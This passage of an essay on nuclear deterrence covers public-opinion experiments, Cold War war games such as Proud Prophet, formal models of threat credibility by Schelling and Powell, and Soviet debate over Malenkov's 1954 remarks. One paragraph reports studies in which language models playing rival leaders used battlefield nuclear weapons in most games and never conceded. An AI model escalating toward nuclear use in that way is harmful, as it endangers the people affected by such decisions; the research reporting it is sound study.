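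Most of the arguments, including those about international law and the military usefulness of nuclear weapons, had modest effects that counterarguments could reverse. The exception was a warning that American nuclear use might set a precedent and make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons later against the United States or its allies. In *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs, Valentino reports that this message "stuck" even when people heard the case against it.

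The same concern had appeared in the earlier study, where most people who rejected the nuclear option said they feared setting a dangerous precedent, and fewer gave moral reasons. A precedent is a more distant danger than retaliation, but it still threatens the country that uses the weapon, so people can take it seriously even if the target has no nuclear weapons.

Sagan and Valentino's approach gives some idea of how well the effect of a warning about nuclear winter would last. The information is new to most people, and a famine that kills billions is hard to ignore. Ingram's poll partly tests whether the warning still works when someone argues for retaliation. Everyone who saw the graphics then read an invented expert's argument that a proportional nuclear response was essential, and support for such a response was still lower among them. But the expert did not dispute the science. A government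 that wanted to retaliate could point to the Los Alamos simulations that produced no nuclear winter, or argue that a few strikes on military targets would put little soot into the air. Ingram also asked for people's views right after showing them the graphics, so the poll does not measure how long the effect would last.

### From voters to officials

Public opinion on nuclear use matters mainly if it influences the people who decide whether to launch. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and with British and American government employees. Public support for nuclear use made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also affected whether they thought national leaders would order a strike. Allison and colleagues cite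 related research from 2021 in which public opposition made military officers more reluctant to recommend force.

But officials may not respond to information as the public does. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the two groups differ partly because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, a one-minute graphic should affect a member of the public more than an official who has already studied the subject. Logan notes that if public support for nuclear use is high and easy to change, non-use may depend on the restraint of officials.

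### What officials said in war games

War games from the Cold War give a better idea of how officials reason. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials and officers, including McGeorge Bundy, played through international crises against opponents with and without nuclear weapons, then discussed their decisions at length. Because the crises were invented, the government has been readier to release these discussions than records of real crises.

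Tannenwald had searched the records of real decisions for moral objections to the bomb. Pauly looked for these and four other kinds of reasoning in the records of the games. Ludvik (2019) gives the counts in *Article Review 120*.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
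| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Fear of retaliation was the only recorded reason for restraint in five games, and lack of military need was the only one in one game. The other reasons always appeared in combination. So fear alone seems able to restrain officials, but the records don't show whether concern about reputation or ethics alone could.

The officials almost never mentioned precedent, although it was the most persistent concern among the public in Sagan and Valentino's experiment. Some of this difference may be in labeling, since worries about a country's reputation and about the example it sets are closely related. Paul treats both as part of the tradition of non-use.

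Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for instance, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and doubted that they could prevent escalation. Pauly counted this only as fear of retaliation, but it could equally count as lack of military need. Most of the published scenario descriptions are also only a few words long, such as "Poland crisis". If that game resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when Western governments stayed out, it is not surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons.

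One game's result is harder to dismiss because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible. Even so, the players acting as American policymakers could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Their restraint seems to have come from doubt that the weapons would achieve anything rather than from fear.

The low count for ethics is evidence against a strong taboo among officials, as Ludvik argues, but it is not conclusive, because people can make a moral choice without describing it as one. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) explores this in a history of games at RAND in the 1950s. Many people there had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few took nuclear war lightly. Even so, the mathematicians were quick to launch in their games, while the social scientists held back in theirs.

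Results therefore depend heavily on who plays and how the game works. Pauly also found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Ludvik sees this as a reason not to treat surveys of the public as a guide to what leaders would do.

### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, the most famous nuclear war game, ended in catastrophe. The Pentagon held it in 1983, when Soviet-American tension was high, to test its war plans. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, describes how it worked. Thomas Schelling had proposed the game and led the umpires. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere took part, and the fighting phase ran around the clock for 12 days. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint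 Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions for the American side, using stand-ins to hide their involvement. American officials and analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as they understood them.

In the game, the war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, then the West German capital, followed by an invasion. When Soviet-led forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet side replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides moved on to larger nuclear weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and then to strategic weapons aimed at military targets, which also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger then ordered a general nuclear attack, the last stage in NATO's doctrine. The simulated war killed about half a billion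 people.

Neither side in the game had wanted a nuclear war. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but the Soviet team escalated instead. This is good evidence that the American plan was fragile, but weaker evidence of what the Soviet Union would have done, because Americans played the Soviet team. The players were also there to carry out existing plans, which may have made it harder for them to stop.

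Paul Bracken, a political scientist who recorded the game's events, reports that Weinberger and Vessey rejected several strategic ideas afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warheads land. If Bracken is right, imagining the consequences in detail made two of the most senior American officials less willing to use nuclear weapons. But Bracken was a participant, and the Pentagon blacked out much of the official report before releasing it.

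A popular retelling, *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, says every scenario ended in total destruction, however the war began, but War Room describes only one sequence of events. Even several runs would not show that escalation was inevitable if the same people followed the same plans each time. Games with other designs have had mixed results. In a more recent game about a war between the United States and China, three of 15 runs ended in general nuclear war.

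### Players who risk nothing

Players know that nobody will die, which could distort a game in either direction. They might use nuclear weapons more readily out of curiosity, or hold back because their superiors are watching. The share of games that end in nuclear war is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a real crisis would.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no lives or cities to lose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Battlefield nuclear weapons exploded in 95 percent of the games, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Payne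 suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. Models looked far more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models separate multiple-choice questions about crises. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts games and the benchmark's counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, so even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at every decision would put at least one use in nearly half of them. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that models learn from published writing on strategy, which has much more about making threats than about accepting defeat. They conclude that such games provide evidence about the models and not about how people would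 behave.

Panda and Reddie think that games with human players are most useful for studying how and why people reach decisions. Players can misread a signal, overlook a warning or run out of time to check what has happened, even when no one is in real danger. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He could judge whether the discussions felt similar, but not whether players would make the same choices with their families at risk.

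Survey experiments avoid part of the problem by comparing groups. None of Ingram's respondents faced any danger, so its absence cannot explain why those who saw the graphics answered differently. But the effect could be larger or smaller in a real crisis. People who had just seen pictures of an actual nuclear attack might learn little from a graphic, or they might study it much more closely.

### First use and retaliation

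Ingram's poll found a fall in support for retaliating with nuclear weapons after Russia had already used them. It did not test support for using them first, so it does not show that people became less willing to start a nuclear war. Ingram expects that better public knowledge would reduce support for both retaliation and first use.

Public opposition to first use gives a government one more reason not to start a nuclear war, but public opposition to retaliation may weaken deterrence by making it harder to convince an enemy that the government would respond. The experiment with British and American officials gives some reason to worry about this. The officials found other countries' nuclear threats more credible when public opinion was favourable, so known public opposition might make such threats less credible. Koch and Wells found that an explicit risk of retaliation made Americans less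 willing to support a strike. If people in other countries react similarly, an attacker's public may become more willing to support a strike when retaliation looks unlikely.

No experiment has measured both effects together, and the overall result could depend on which non-nuclear responses the threatened side is willing to make. In Ingram's survey, 84 percent of British and 78 percent of American respondents supported a push for total global sanctions on Russia, and non-nuclear attacks on Russian forces in Ukraine had much more support than a nuclear strike. An attacker that feared those responses might be deterred even if it was sure that nobody would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

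## Why a threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe

A government that has promised to answer an attack with nuclear weapons must still decide, after the attack, whether to keep its promise. If keeping it would destroy the government's own country, the attacker may expect no response. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) noted that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them, or even be irrational. This problem is most extreme when the threat is to start a war that nobody would survive.

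### When a worse war deters less

The attacker's threshold, q > B / (B + C), also has another form. The attacker should hold back as long as

C × q / (1 − q) > B

Making the war worse raises C, the attacker's loss. But it may also lower q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, because the victim has more reason not to retaliate. The table shows both effects with B set at 1.

| Attacker's loss (C) | Chance it gives to retaliation (q) | C × q / (1 − q) | Does the threat work? |
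|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 2.25 | Yes |
| 99 | 20% | 24.75 | Yes |
| 99 | 5% | 5.2 | Yes |
| 99 | 1% | 1.0 | Borderline |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.5 | No |

Exaggerating the damage of a war weakens the threat only if it also makes retaliation seem much less likely. If everyone comes to believe that the war would bring a loss of 99 instead of 9, the threat becomes much stronger as long as q, the perceived chance of retaliation, stays at 20 percent. It is still stronger than before if q drops to 5 percent. Below about 2.2 percent it is weaker than before, and below 1 percent it fails.

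How far q would fall depends on why the victim would retaliate. Slantchev's lecture notes on credible commitments include a game in which both sides simply calculate. Two governments each choose whether to escalate a crisis. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, they go to war and each loses 5. Slantchev predicts that each will escalate 20 percent of the time, because at that rate neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. If each would lose D in a war instead of 5, the same reasoning gives a rate of 1/D, so a loss of 100 cuts the rate to 1 percent. The chance that both escalate then falls from 4 percent to 0.01 percent. But the threat of war is no stronger a deterrent in this game, because the war is twenty times worse and the other side is twenty times less likely to escalate, which leaves the expected loss from escalating into a war unchanged.

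Real leaders may also retaliate out of anger or by mistake, and those causes may not disappear as the war gets worse. If they keep q from falling below 2 percent, a C of 99 is enough to deter the attacker, and a C of 999 deters it easily. Most of the fixes strategists have proposed since the 1950s are meant to keep q above a minimum of this kind.

### Massive retaliation and the defence of Europe

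In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, who had wanted to break the "tabu" on atomic weapons, announced that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter aggression against its allies. This was cheaper than matching the Soviet army, and the threat was fairly believable while the Soviet Union had few ways to strike American cities. By the late 1950s it was gaining more. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard academic, objected in his first major book that it made no sense to "threaten suicide in order to prevent eventual death" (quoted in Time's *Kissinger*). He thought the policy left no option between surrender and annihilation, and proposed limited nuclear war instead, an idea he later backed away from.

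The hardest case was West Berlin, the Western-held half of a city surrounded by East Germany. NATO had no hope of defending it with conventional forces. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), thinks it is only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence was entirely about West Berlin.

In 1967, NATO replaced massive retaliation with flexible response. The alliance could meet an attack at the level the enemy chose, escalate deliberately, or launch a general nuclear attack, and it would not say in advance which it would do. This gave a president more options to try before a general nuclear attack, but did not make that attack any more attractive. An article in The New York Review of Books described the strategy as a "cosmic bluff". If the Soviet Union called the bluff, the president would have to choose between mutual catastrophe and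 capitulation. The bluff would stop deterring Soviet leaders once they decided that no president would choose catastrophe.

Kissinger had helped run this strategy as secretary of state. In September 1979, at a conference in Brussels on NATO's next thirty years, he told the allies that it was absurd to base Western strategy on "the credibility of the threat of mutual suicide". Time printed excerpts from the speech, including his complaint that liberal and humane people were now advocating "the most bloodthirsty strategies".

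He was partly correcting himself. In 1974, defending an arms control agreement in Moscow, he had asked reporters, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" In 1979 he told the Senate that he regretted the question and blamed it on exhaustion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted both remarks along with part of the Brussels speech, in which he explained why equality was a problem. NATO had relied on the larger American nuclear arsenal to make up for its weaker armies, and it lost that advantage when the two arsenals became equal. The Soviet Union kept the advantage it had always relied on, which was stronger forces near its own borders.

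The speech is good evidence that someone who knew the American government well doubted that a president would carry out the threat, but not that Soviet leaders doubted it. They may have had no wish to invade, as Mueller argues, or thought that even a small chance of retaliation was too much. Kissinger may also have weakened the threat by calling it absurd, since hearing this from a former secretary of state gives the enemy a reason to lower q.

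Three months later NATO decided to put new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. Time's *NATO* set out the reasoning. If NATO used these missiles, Moscow might retaliate against Europe rather than the United States, and the destruction, though tremendous, would fall far short of a holocaust. An American president might therefore be more willing to use them. The threat became more believable because a nuclear war was more likely to stay in Europe, which many Europeans could not find reassuring.

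### Retaliation at home and first use abroad

Pollack thinks it is not hard to make an enemy believe that a country would retaliate with nuclear weapons if it suffered a nuclear attack, because "vengeance alone is a powerful motivator". It is much harder to convince anyone that a government would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack on another country.

A government has more to lose by using nuclear weapons first than by retaliating after most of its country has been destroyed. Suppose it counts the destruction of its own country as a loss of 100 and the conquest of an ally as a loss of 10. If using nuclear weapons first would save the ally, it should do so only if it thinks the enemy is less than 10 percent likely to destroy its country in return. Now suppose an enemy attack has already destroyed nine-tenths of its country. Retaliating risks at most the remaining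 10, and a wish for revenge or a hope of preventing further attacks could easily outweigh that.

Lübkemeier (2025), in *Mapping the Realm of the Unknown*, compares Hawaii with NATO's European members, which are also an ocean away from the American mainland. Hawaii needs no treaty to have American nuclear protection, because everyone knows that Washington would treat an attack on it as an attack on the United States. European countries have a written promise, which Lübkemeier calls a commitment rather than a guarantee, because the survival of the United States will always come first. An extended deterrent must also be credible to the enemy, reassuring to the ally, and tolerably risky for the protector. The missiles of 1979 show how improving one of these can worsen another.

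A threat to retaliate for an attack at home can also be hard to believe. An attack limited to missile silos and bomber bases would leave most of the victim's cities standing, and the victim would risk losing them if it hit back at the enemy's cities. American strategists worried a great deal about such an attack in the late 1970s. A leader can also disown the threat. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British opposition from 2015 to 2020, said that as prime minister he would not authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Sukin and Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, cite this as an example of how domestic politics can cast doubt on a country's deterrent even when its submarines are fully operational.

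Belief in a world-ending war weakens the threat to retaliate in a different way. A threat of revenge is easy to believe when the victim has nothing left to lose, but a government that expects a nuclear winter thinks its own retaliation could kill its surviving citizens, along with billions of people in countries that had no part in the war. Sagan warned that an attacker might ruin itself even if no one fired back, and the same warning applies to a country that retaliates. An attacker that thinks its victim expects a nuclear winter therefore has some reason to expect restraint, even after a devastating strike.

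### Automatic and delegated retaliation

One way to make retaliation believable is to make it automatic, so that no one can back down. Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine worked this way. Slantchev recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a similar claim about real weapons, telling the Americans that Berlin's value to either side did not matter because Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting began.

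A machine that can detect a scattered attack will sometimes mistake something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, for an attack. Unless somebody can stop the response, even a tiny error rate will eventually produce a war. But if somebody can stop it, an enemy can again doubt that the response would come. The US Air Force faced this choice with the bombers it kept in the air during the Cold War. Under its "fail-safe" rule, the crews flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. The air force had decided that the bombers should not attack if communications failed, even though the Soviet Union might have caused the failure by jamming American radios or destroying command posts.

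A government can instead hand the decision to people who would be quicker to act. Slantchev mentions that France considered giving its armed forces control over nuclear weapons, and that there were serious proposals to give West Germany direct control over some of NATO's. West Germans would have been defending their own towns, so a Soviet planner would have found their threat easier to believe than an American one. But handing over the decision means more people can start a nuclear war, including people who are exhausted, cut off from their superiors or wrong about what is happening. An opponent may also reasonably doubt that a leader has given up control, because leaders have seldom wanted to.

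### Troops as a tripwire

The United States kept about 300,000 troops in Europe in the 1970s, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Although they were not expected to defeat the Soviet army alone, their presence meant that the Soviet Union could not take Western Europe without killing many Americans. Slantchev argues that a president would then have to fight, even if the country cared little about Europe.

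The troops also made it harder to use what strategists call salami tactics, advancing by small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war. A government might send advisers to a disputed city, then tanks to protect the advisers, then a division to protect the tanks. To get past a large American force, it would have to attack in strength, which would make its intentions unmistakable.

But a tripwire makes an American war more certain without making an American nuclear attack more certain. A president who had lost 50,000 soldiers would be under enormous pressure to act, but using nuclear weapons would still risk the loss of New York and Chicago. The president might respond with more conventional fighting or offer to negotiate. A government can also bring its troops home. Congress tried repeatedly to do so in the 1970s, and Kissinger proposed in Time's *A Plan to Reshape NATO* that the United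 States withdraw up to half its ground forces from Europe if the allies would not take more responsibility for their own defence. The threat to withdraw may have been useful in arguments with allies, but it also reminded Moscow that the troops could leave.

### Limited options and the case for fighting a nuclear war

If a threat to destroy a whole country is too large to believe, a smaller one may work better. In the table above, a retaliation that would do the attacker 9 units of harm and has a 20 percent chance of happening deters it, while one that would do 99 units and has a 0.5 percent chance does not. In 1974 President Richard Nixon signed NSDM-242, a directive for planners to prepare limited nuclear strikes as well as all-out ones. Payne and Costlow (2023) write in *Back to the Future* that every later administration accepted the direction it set.

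A limited strike need not do much military damage. Lübkemeier describes what he calls deterrence by escalation, in which a government explodes one or a few nuclear weapons to convince the enemy that continuing the war will bring it far more harm than it expected, and so persuade it to stop. He thinks NATO should keep this option because, if deterrence had already failed, somebody would have to try to end the war before it grew.

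In *Victory Is Possible*, a 1980 article in *Foreign Policy*, Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States could not credibly threaten a war that it had no plan to survive. They reasoned that a president who knew that Soviet missiles would destroy American cities in return would be deterred from carrying out the threat. They wanted plans to defeat the Soviet state, especially by destroying the leadership's means of political control. They also wanted the United States to limit the damage to itself by attacking Soviet missiles, building missile defences and sheltering its population. They thought this could hold American deaths to roughly 20 million, which would make American threats easier to believe.

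Some people who did not talk about victory supported parts of this argument. In April 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, which President Reagan had set up to study American missiles, said that "deterrence is not, and cannot be, bluff". It wanted weapons that could destroy command bunkers and missile silos because it judged that Soviet leaders valued these most, and it warned against assuming that they feared the same things as Americans. But the commission promised only to leave the Soviet Union "far worse off than if they had never begun". It also wanted arms control agreements, and thought accurate land-based missiles would help deter limited attacks because the United States could use them promptly and with some control.

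Robert Jervis answered the war-fighting school in several works, including his 1984 book, arguing that planners could not escape mutual vulnerability. To keep deaths down to 20 million, the missile attacks, the defences and the shelters would all have to work the first time anyone used them together, against an enemy that could add more warheads or aim more of them at cities. No president could count on that, and even if everything worked, the result would still be the worst disaster in American history.

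Jervis also argued that a government can deter without having a way to win. He thought it unnecessary to match the Soviet Union at every level of fighting, because even the side winning a limited nuclear war would have to fear escalation.

Gray and Payne had a stronger argument than Jervis about the weakness of a threat to destroy cities, but a weaker one about the remedy they proposed. Threatening a limited strike has a similar weakness, and is most useful when nobody knows whether the strike would stay limited. If both sides are confident that it would, the threat is believable but less frightening. If they expect it to grow into a general war, as it did in the Proud Prophet war game, a president has almost as much reason to hold back as with an attack on cities.

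### Seeming irrational

People may believe a terrible threat from a leader who appears mad, even if he has no good reason to carry it out. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled that Nixon called this the "madman theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and had armed bombers fly towards the Soviet Union, but Moscow did not give him the help with Vietnam that he wanted.

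The method can raise q, but it can also make an enemy afraid to wait. Suppose that B is 1 and C is 99, so that a threat works if q is above 1 percent. A leader's wild behaviour raises q from 0.5 percent to 5 percent, which would be enough on its own. But the enemy now also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this leader will attack first. By the formula for crisis stability, the threshold rises to 10.9 percent, so the threat fails even though it has become more believable.

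Compellence, or forcing an adversary to change its behavior, is harder still, because the adversary has little reason to believe a madman's promise to end the pressure if it complies. Frequent wild threats also lose their effect. Sukin and Seitz observe that a nuclear signal works only if people believe it, and that leaders who regularly use nuclear bluster have damaged their own credibility.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

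In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling described how a leader can threaten nuclear war without claiming that he would choose it. The leader can take a step that might lead to war without anyone deciding to start it. The message to the other side is then, in Schelling's words, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

He pictured two climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff. If one threatens to jump and pull the other down, the other has no reason to believe it. But a climber can walk closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and start to dance. Both are now in real danger, and the one less able to bear it will give in. According to a popular account of this idea quoted by the History News Network, nobody would believe a threat to drag both people over the edge, but they might believe a threat to take a 60 percent chance of it.

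Suppose that in a crisis over a city, each side would lose 1,000 in a general war, and the city is worth 20 to the government defending it and 10 to the one trying to take it. The defender cannot credibly threaten to start the war, since it would lose 1,000 to save 20. Instead it sends an armed convoy, which creates a 1.5 percent chance that fighting will break out and grow into a general war. That risk is an expected loss of 15 for each side, which the defender will accept to keep the city but the challenger will not accept to gain it, so the challenger should back down.

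Exaggerating the harm of a war therefore does not ruin the threat, because the defender can threaten a smaller chance of it. If both sides come to believe that the war would mean a loss of 10,000, the defender can produce exactly the same result with a risk of 0.15 percent. But nobody can measure a risk so finely. If the smallest useful move, such as an alert or a convoy, carries a risk of at least half a percent, the expected loss to each side is now at least 50, which is too much for either to accept. Whichever government has to move next is then likely to give up. This is one reason a blockade, which left the next dangerous step to the Soviet Union, suited Kennedy in 1962.

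Schelling applied the idea to Europe in a 1962 article. According to Arms Control Wonk, he argued that NATO's nuclear weapons near the front were valuable mainly because they made an invasion more likely to lead to a local nuclear exchange, and then to a strategic one. He had little faith in their ability to win a land war. On this view, the danger of losing control was useful, but after the Cuban crisis officials were less inclined to think that nuclear danger needed increasing.

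### Powell's contest of resolve

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal theory. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve, R, as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. A simple version shows where R comes from. Let W be what a government gains by prevailing, L what it loses by backing down, and D what it loses in a nuclear war. At a risk of r, carrying on is worth (1 − r) × W − r × D, and backing down costs L. Carrying on is better as long as r is below

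R = (W + L) / (W + D)

If W and L are both 10 and D is 90, R is 20 percent. If D is 990, R is 2 percent. Resolve therefore rises with the stakes and falls as the catastrophe gets worse. A rival for which W and L are both 5 would have an R of about 10.5 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second. The more resolute side is still about twice as resolute, so if both believe in the same larger catastrophe, the same side should win at a much lower risk. (If only one of them believes in it, only that one loses resolve.)

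According to Powell, crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. If both governments know which is more resolute, the other doesn't start a crisis because it knows it would eventually have to give in. Once a crisis begins, the two sides take turns raising the risk until one finds it intolerable or events get out of control. Powell objects to critics who describe brinkmanship as eagerness for danger, and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side coldly deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

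In Powell's theory, a worse catastrophe should make crises less dangerous, because someone would give in at a lower level of risk. It should not end crises, because each government can still misjudge the other's resolve. By contrast, a missile defence would embolden the United States in a crisis. Powell concludes that unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear strike on the country more likely, even if American leaders knew exactly how good it was.

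In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) reject the common assumption that war is the worst outcome for both sides in a nuclear crisis. Many theorists make this assumption when they model a crisis on Chicken, the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is worst for both. Zagare and Kilgour point out that it would then never be rational to resist an opponent who is certain to go ahead, so any war must be an accident or an act of madness. They think theorists have not justified the assumption. A government might prefer a terrible war to conquest, and if its enemy knows this, its threat to fight is believable without relying on chance. But the more people accept that nuclear war would end civilization, the fewer governments are likely to have that preference, and the better Chicken describes a nuclear crisis.

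### Accidents still leave a choice

In 1985, Powell noticed a gap in Schelling's solution. An accident cannot start a nuclear war unless a leader decides to respond with nuclear weapons. If leaders always decide rationally, they will stop after the accident, so there is, in Powell's words, "nothing to be left to chance". Kennedy did stop in October 1962, when he put off retaliating for the U-2 shot down over Cuba.

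Pauly and McDermott tried to close this gap in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They argue that chance works through leaders' decisions, because nobody can be sure how a frightened, angry or humiliated person will decide. On this view, a climber who falls off Schelling's cliff lands on a ledge, hurt but still able to choose whether to climb back up or go further down. The other climber does not know which the fallen climber will choose.

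Pauly and McDermott find three sources of this uncertainty. The first is accidents, which put leaders in situations they did not choose. Leaders can make accidents more likely by raising alert levels or letting pilots fly dangerously close to enemy aircraft. Second, leaders may lose control of themselves and panic, want revenge, or act on a false alarm, such as those American radars were liable to give after being hastily turned south during the Cuban crisis. Third, they may lose control of others, such as a commander with authority to fire or an enemy in a limited war. Pauly and McDermott quote the Japanese general Hideki Tojo, who said in 1941 that a man sometimes has to jump with his eyes closed from the veranda of Kiyomizu Temple. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor soon afterwards, although its leaders knew they were taking a tremendous risk.

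If they are right, q has a floor. An attacker who is certain that retaliation would be irrational might still be unsure that it wouldn't happen, and if C is large enough, that doubt would be enough to deter an attack. This is the best answer to the fear that belief in a world-ending war makes every nuclear threat look empty. But their evidence consists of historical examples and general findings about human psychology, which cannot show how high the floor is. Emotion can also make retaliation less likely. A leader who would have been enraged by the loss of a single city might be paralysed by terror of ending the world, so the floor might sink as the expected catastrophe grows.

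A danger also has to be visible to give anyone leverage. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders tend to overestimate their own control and to assume that an opponent's forces are more centrally controlled than they are. Leaders therefore tend to underestimate the risk of accidents. A risk that neither leader notices can still start a war, but it cannot persuade anyone to back down. In 1962, for instance, the secret nuclear torpedo aboard the submarine B-59 did not deter the American destroyers.

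## When one side is more afraid than the other

Schelling described a nuclear crisis as a contest in running a shared risk, which ends when one side can no longer bear the danger. The winner therefore depends on which side is more afraid. Equal fear makes a crisis less dangerous without favouring either side, but if only one side is afraid, the other gains an advantage.

### Two states and a rising risk

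Suppose two states compete in rounds for a prize worth 1 to each, such as an uninhabited island. In the first round both must accept a 1 percent chance of war, in the second a 2 percent chance, and so on until one of them gives up the prize. By Powell's formula for resolve, a state that would lose D in a war and nothing by backing down accepts a risk of up to 1 / (1 + D). That is 10 percent for a state that puts its loss at 9, and 1 percent for a state that puts it at 99.

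If these two states meet, both go through the first round. In the second, the more frightened state gives up because its expected loss of 1.98 exceeds its expected gain of 0.98. Its rival has the same expected gain but an expected loss of only 0.18, and would have accepted eight more rounds.

| Loss for state A | Loss for state B | Who gives up | Total chance of war before then |
|---|---|---|---|
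| 9 | 99 | B, in round 2 | 1% |
| 99 | 99 | Either, in round 2 | 1% |
| 9 | 9 | Either, in round 11 | 43% |

When both states move from a loss of 9 to a loss of 99, the chance of war falls from 43 percent to 1 percent and neither gains an advantage. When only B does, the chance of war falls just as far, but B gives up the prize. (The 43 percent is a high estimate. It assumes that each state considers only the current round and hopes its rival is about to quit. A state that thought ahead to the later rounds would often give up sooner.)

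Neither state can see how afraid the other is. Suppose both put their loss at 9, but each believes the other puts it at 99. At first, each expects to win in the second round after running a 1 percent risk. If each keeps believing the other is about to back down, they run the full 43 percent risk.

The opposite mistake can make a state concede immediately. A state with a loss of 9 will do so if it thinks its rival's loss is only 4, since such a rival would accept a 20 percent risk, but the rival's real loss might be 99. A frightened government can therefore win by seeming unafraid. Every government knows this, so a rival's claim to be unafraid is weak evidence that it is.

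One government may fear a war more than another because it cares less about the prize or has less hope of limiting the damage. The two may also believe different things about the same war. A nuclear winter would harm both sides, so if both believed in it equally, neither would gain much of an advantage. In 1955 Soviet leaders worried that a belief like this was spreading on their own side.

### Malenkov and the end of civilization

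Soviet leaders had long told their people that another world war would destroy only capitalism. In 1950 Vyacheslav Molotov, a senior member of the leadership, promised that such a war would "sweep away imperialism from the world", according to TIME's *Number 2 1/2*. On 12 March 1954, eleven days after the United States tested a very large hydrogen bomb, Premier Georgy Malenkov instead told voters that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization", as translated in TIME's *Facing the Facts*.

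A press clipping released by the NSA has a longer version of the sentence, in which Malenkov argued that cold war policies were preparing the way for such a war and that tensions should therefore be relaxed. He proposed no concessions. He soon returned to the usual line, and later that spring he told the Soviet parliament that any aggressor "would be crushed". Time reported that Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, told the parliament's other chamber that a war would end in the collapse of capitalism.

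Khrushchev and Molotov returned to Malenkov's statement on 31 January 1955, at a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee. The transcript is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Khrushchev complained that foreigners had quoted the statement and that some communists had taken it for official policy. Molotov called it a very dangerous error that "even today" played "a demoralizing role". Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, had just repeated the idea in print, and Molotov blamed Malenkov for that. Molotov argued that communists existed to overthrow capitalism, and that no science could justify a statement that made them doubt they would outlive capitalism. He offered no evidence that civilization would survive a nuclear war.

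The Central Committee gave a more strategic reason in its decree, which Khrushchev read to communist members of the parliament on 8 February. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), the committee feared that Malenkov's view would make people passive and so help the "imperialist inciters of a new world war", who were counting on "intimidating people with atomic blackmail". Khrushchev added that such a phrase would "demobilize people" and that a war would end capitalism and expand Soviet territory.

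They were accusing Malenkov, in effect, of raising D on the Soviet side alone. They had some reason to worry, because American bombers could reach Soviet cities far more easily than Soviet bombers could reach American ones. Khrushchev told the Central Committee that the Americans had stirred up trouble over Taiwan and sent the newspaper publisher Hearst to Moscow "to test if we have guts". He said that in 1953 he had been afraid Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender" if the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, came to Moscow for talks.

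### The power struggle

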